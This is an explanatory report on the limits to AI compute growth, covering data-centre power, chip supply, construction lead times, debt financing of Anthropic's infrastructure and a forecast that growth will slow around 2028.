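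Power has been less of an obstacle than it looked in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity has doubled every seven months, so the computing each watt supports has grown roughly 1.4 times a year, faster than the 1.28 times that Epoch AI had assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI expects to have more than 10 GW in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate in 2024 was that the best-supplied company could have about 8 GW for a single run by 2030. OpenAI won't use all its power for one run, but if it reaches 10 GW in 2027, the 2024 estimate will look low.

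Chips are a tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have increased their compute faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Their share was 20 to 30 per cent in 2025. If they started with a quarter of the total and their compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it by the end of 2028. They can't get all of it, because Google and Meta want chips too. Their growth will therefore have to slow towards that of the whole industry, unless chipmakers increase output faster.

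Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer must wait for more compute at different levels of investment. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. At $10 billion to $30 billion, the developer needs a very large data centre or a power plant, which takes two to three years. At $300 billion, it needs a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. A company that doubles its spending every year or so moves through these levels quickly and has to commit the money long before it knows whether the next model will earn it back.

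Epoch AI (2025) also found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, so some of those waits may be overestimated. Chip factories are harder to build quickly.

### Who pays for it

Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, cost about $35 billion for 1.1 GW. The Information reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put the cost of a gigawatt as high as $50 billion. At those prices, the 6 GW needed for the 2030 training run Epoch AI projects would cost $190 billion to $300 billion. The developer could also use the site for many other things, so this isn't the cost of one model, but somebody has to raise the money before the site earns a return.

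AI companies have so far been able to finance the compute they need. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion infrastructure project in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors lent nearly all of the $50 billion. About $34.5 billion went to more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, and $15.2 billion to five data centres.

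Most lenders wanted protection against losses. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of the debt, the larger part of which pays 5.75 per cent interest. The other $4.5 billion pays 8.5 per cent because it has no such guarantee and will be repaid last. For the data centres, Google promised to cover part of the rent if the tenant stops paying. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, so the loans looked sound. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

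The Bank of England has been more worried, warning in late 2025 that the share prices of AI companies looked stretched. Because these companies were borrowing more to build data centres, it said, a sharp fall in those prices could also cause losses for lenders and threaten financial stability.

Anthropic's deals show how losses could spread. Google and Broadcom profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs, and they have promised to cover some of its debts if it can't pay. If Anthropic's revenue fell sharply, they would lose a customer and take on those debts at once. The cloud companies also have less cash to absorb a shock. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five largest would begin to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

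The two assessments are compatible. Epoch AI describes whether developers can borrow now, and the Bank describes what would happen if investors changed their minds. A loss of confidence would probably slow growth faster than a power shortage would, because investors can stop lending in a week. But it would have little effect on sites that are already running or nearly finished, so compute would mostly be affected a year or two later.

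Even without a financial shock, growth will probably slow around 2028, when several of these limits take effect at about the same time. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that another advance like the one since ChatGPT could therefore take 20 to 25 years. This seems to underestimate progress in algorithms, which has recently improved models more than added compute has.

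A milder slowdown would have a fairly small effect. Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year in the summer of 2028 and horizon growth slows in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. If horizons double every 3.6 months until then, models will have reached the 2,000-hour horizon before the slowdown starts. If they double every seven months, models will have reached only about 300 hours, and the slowdown would delay the 2,000-hour horizon from early 2030 to around the end of that year.
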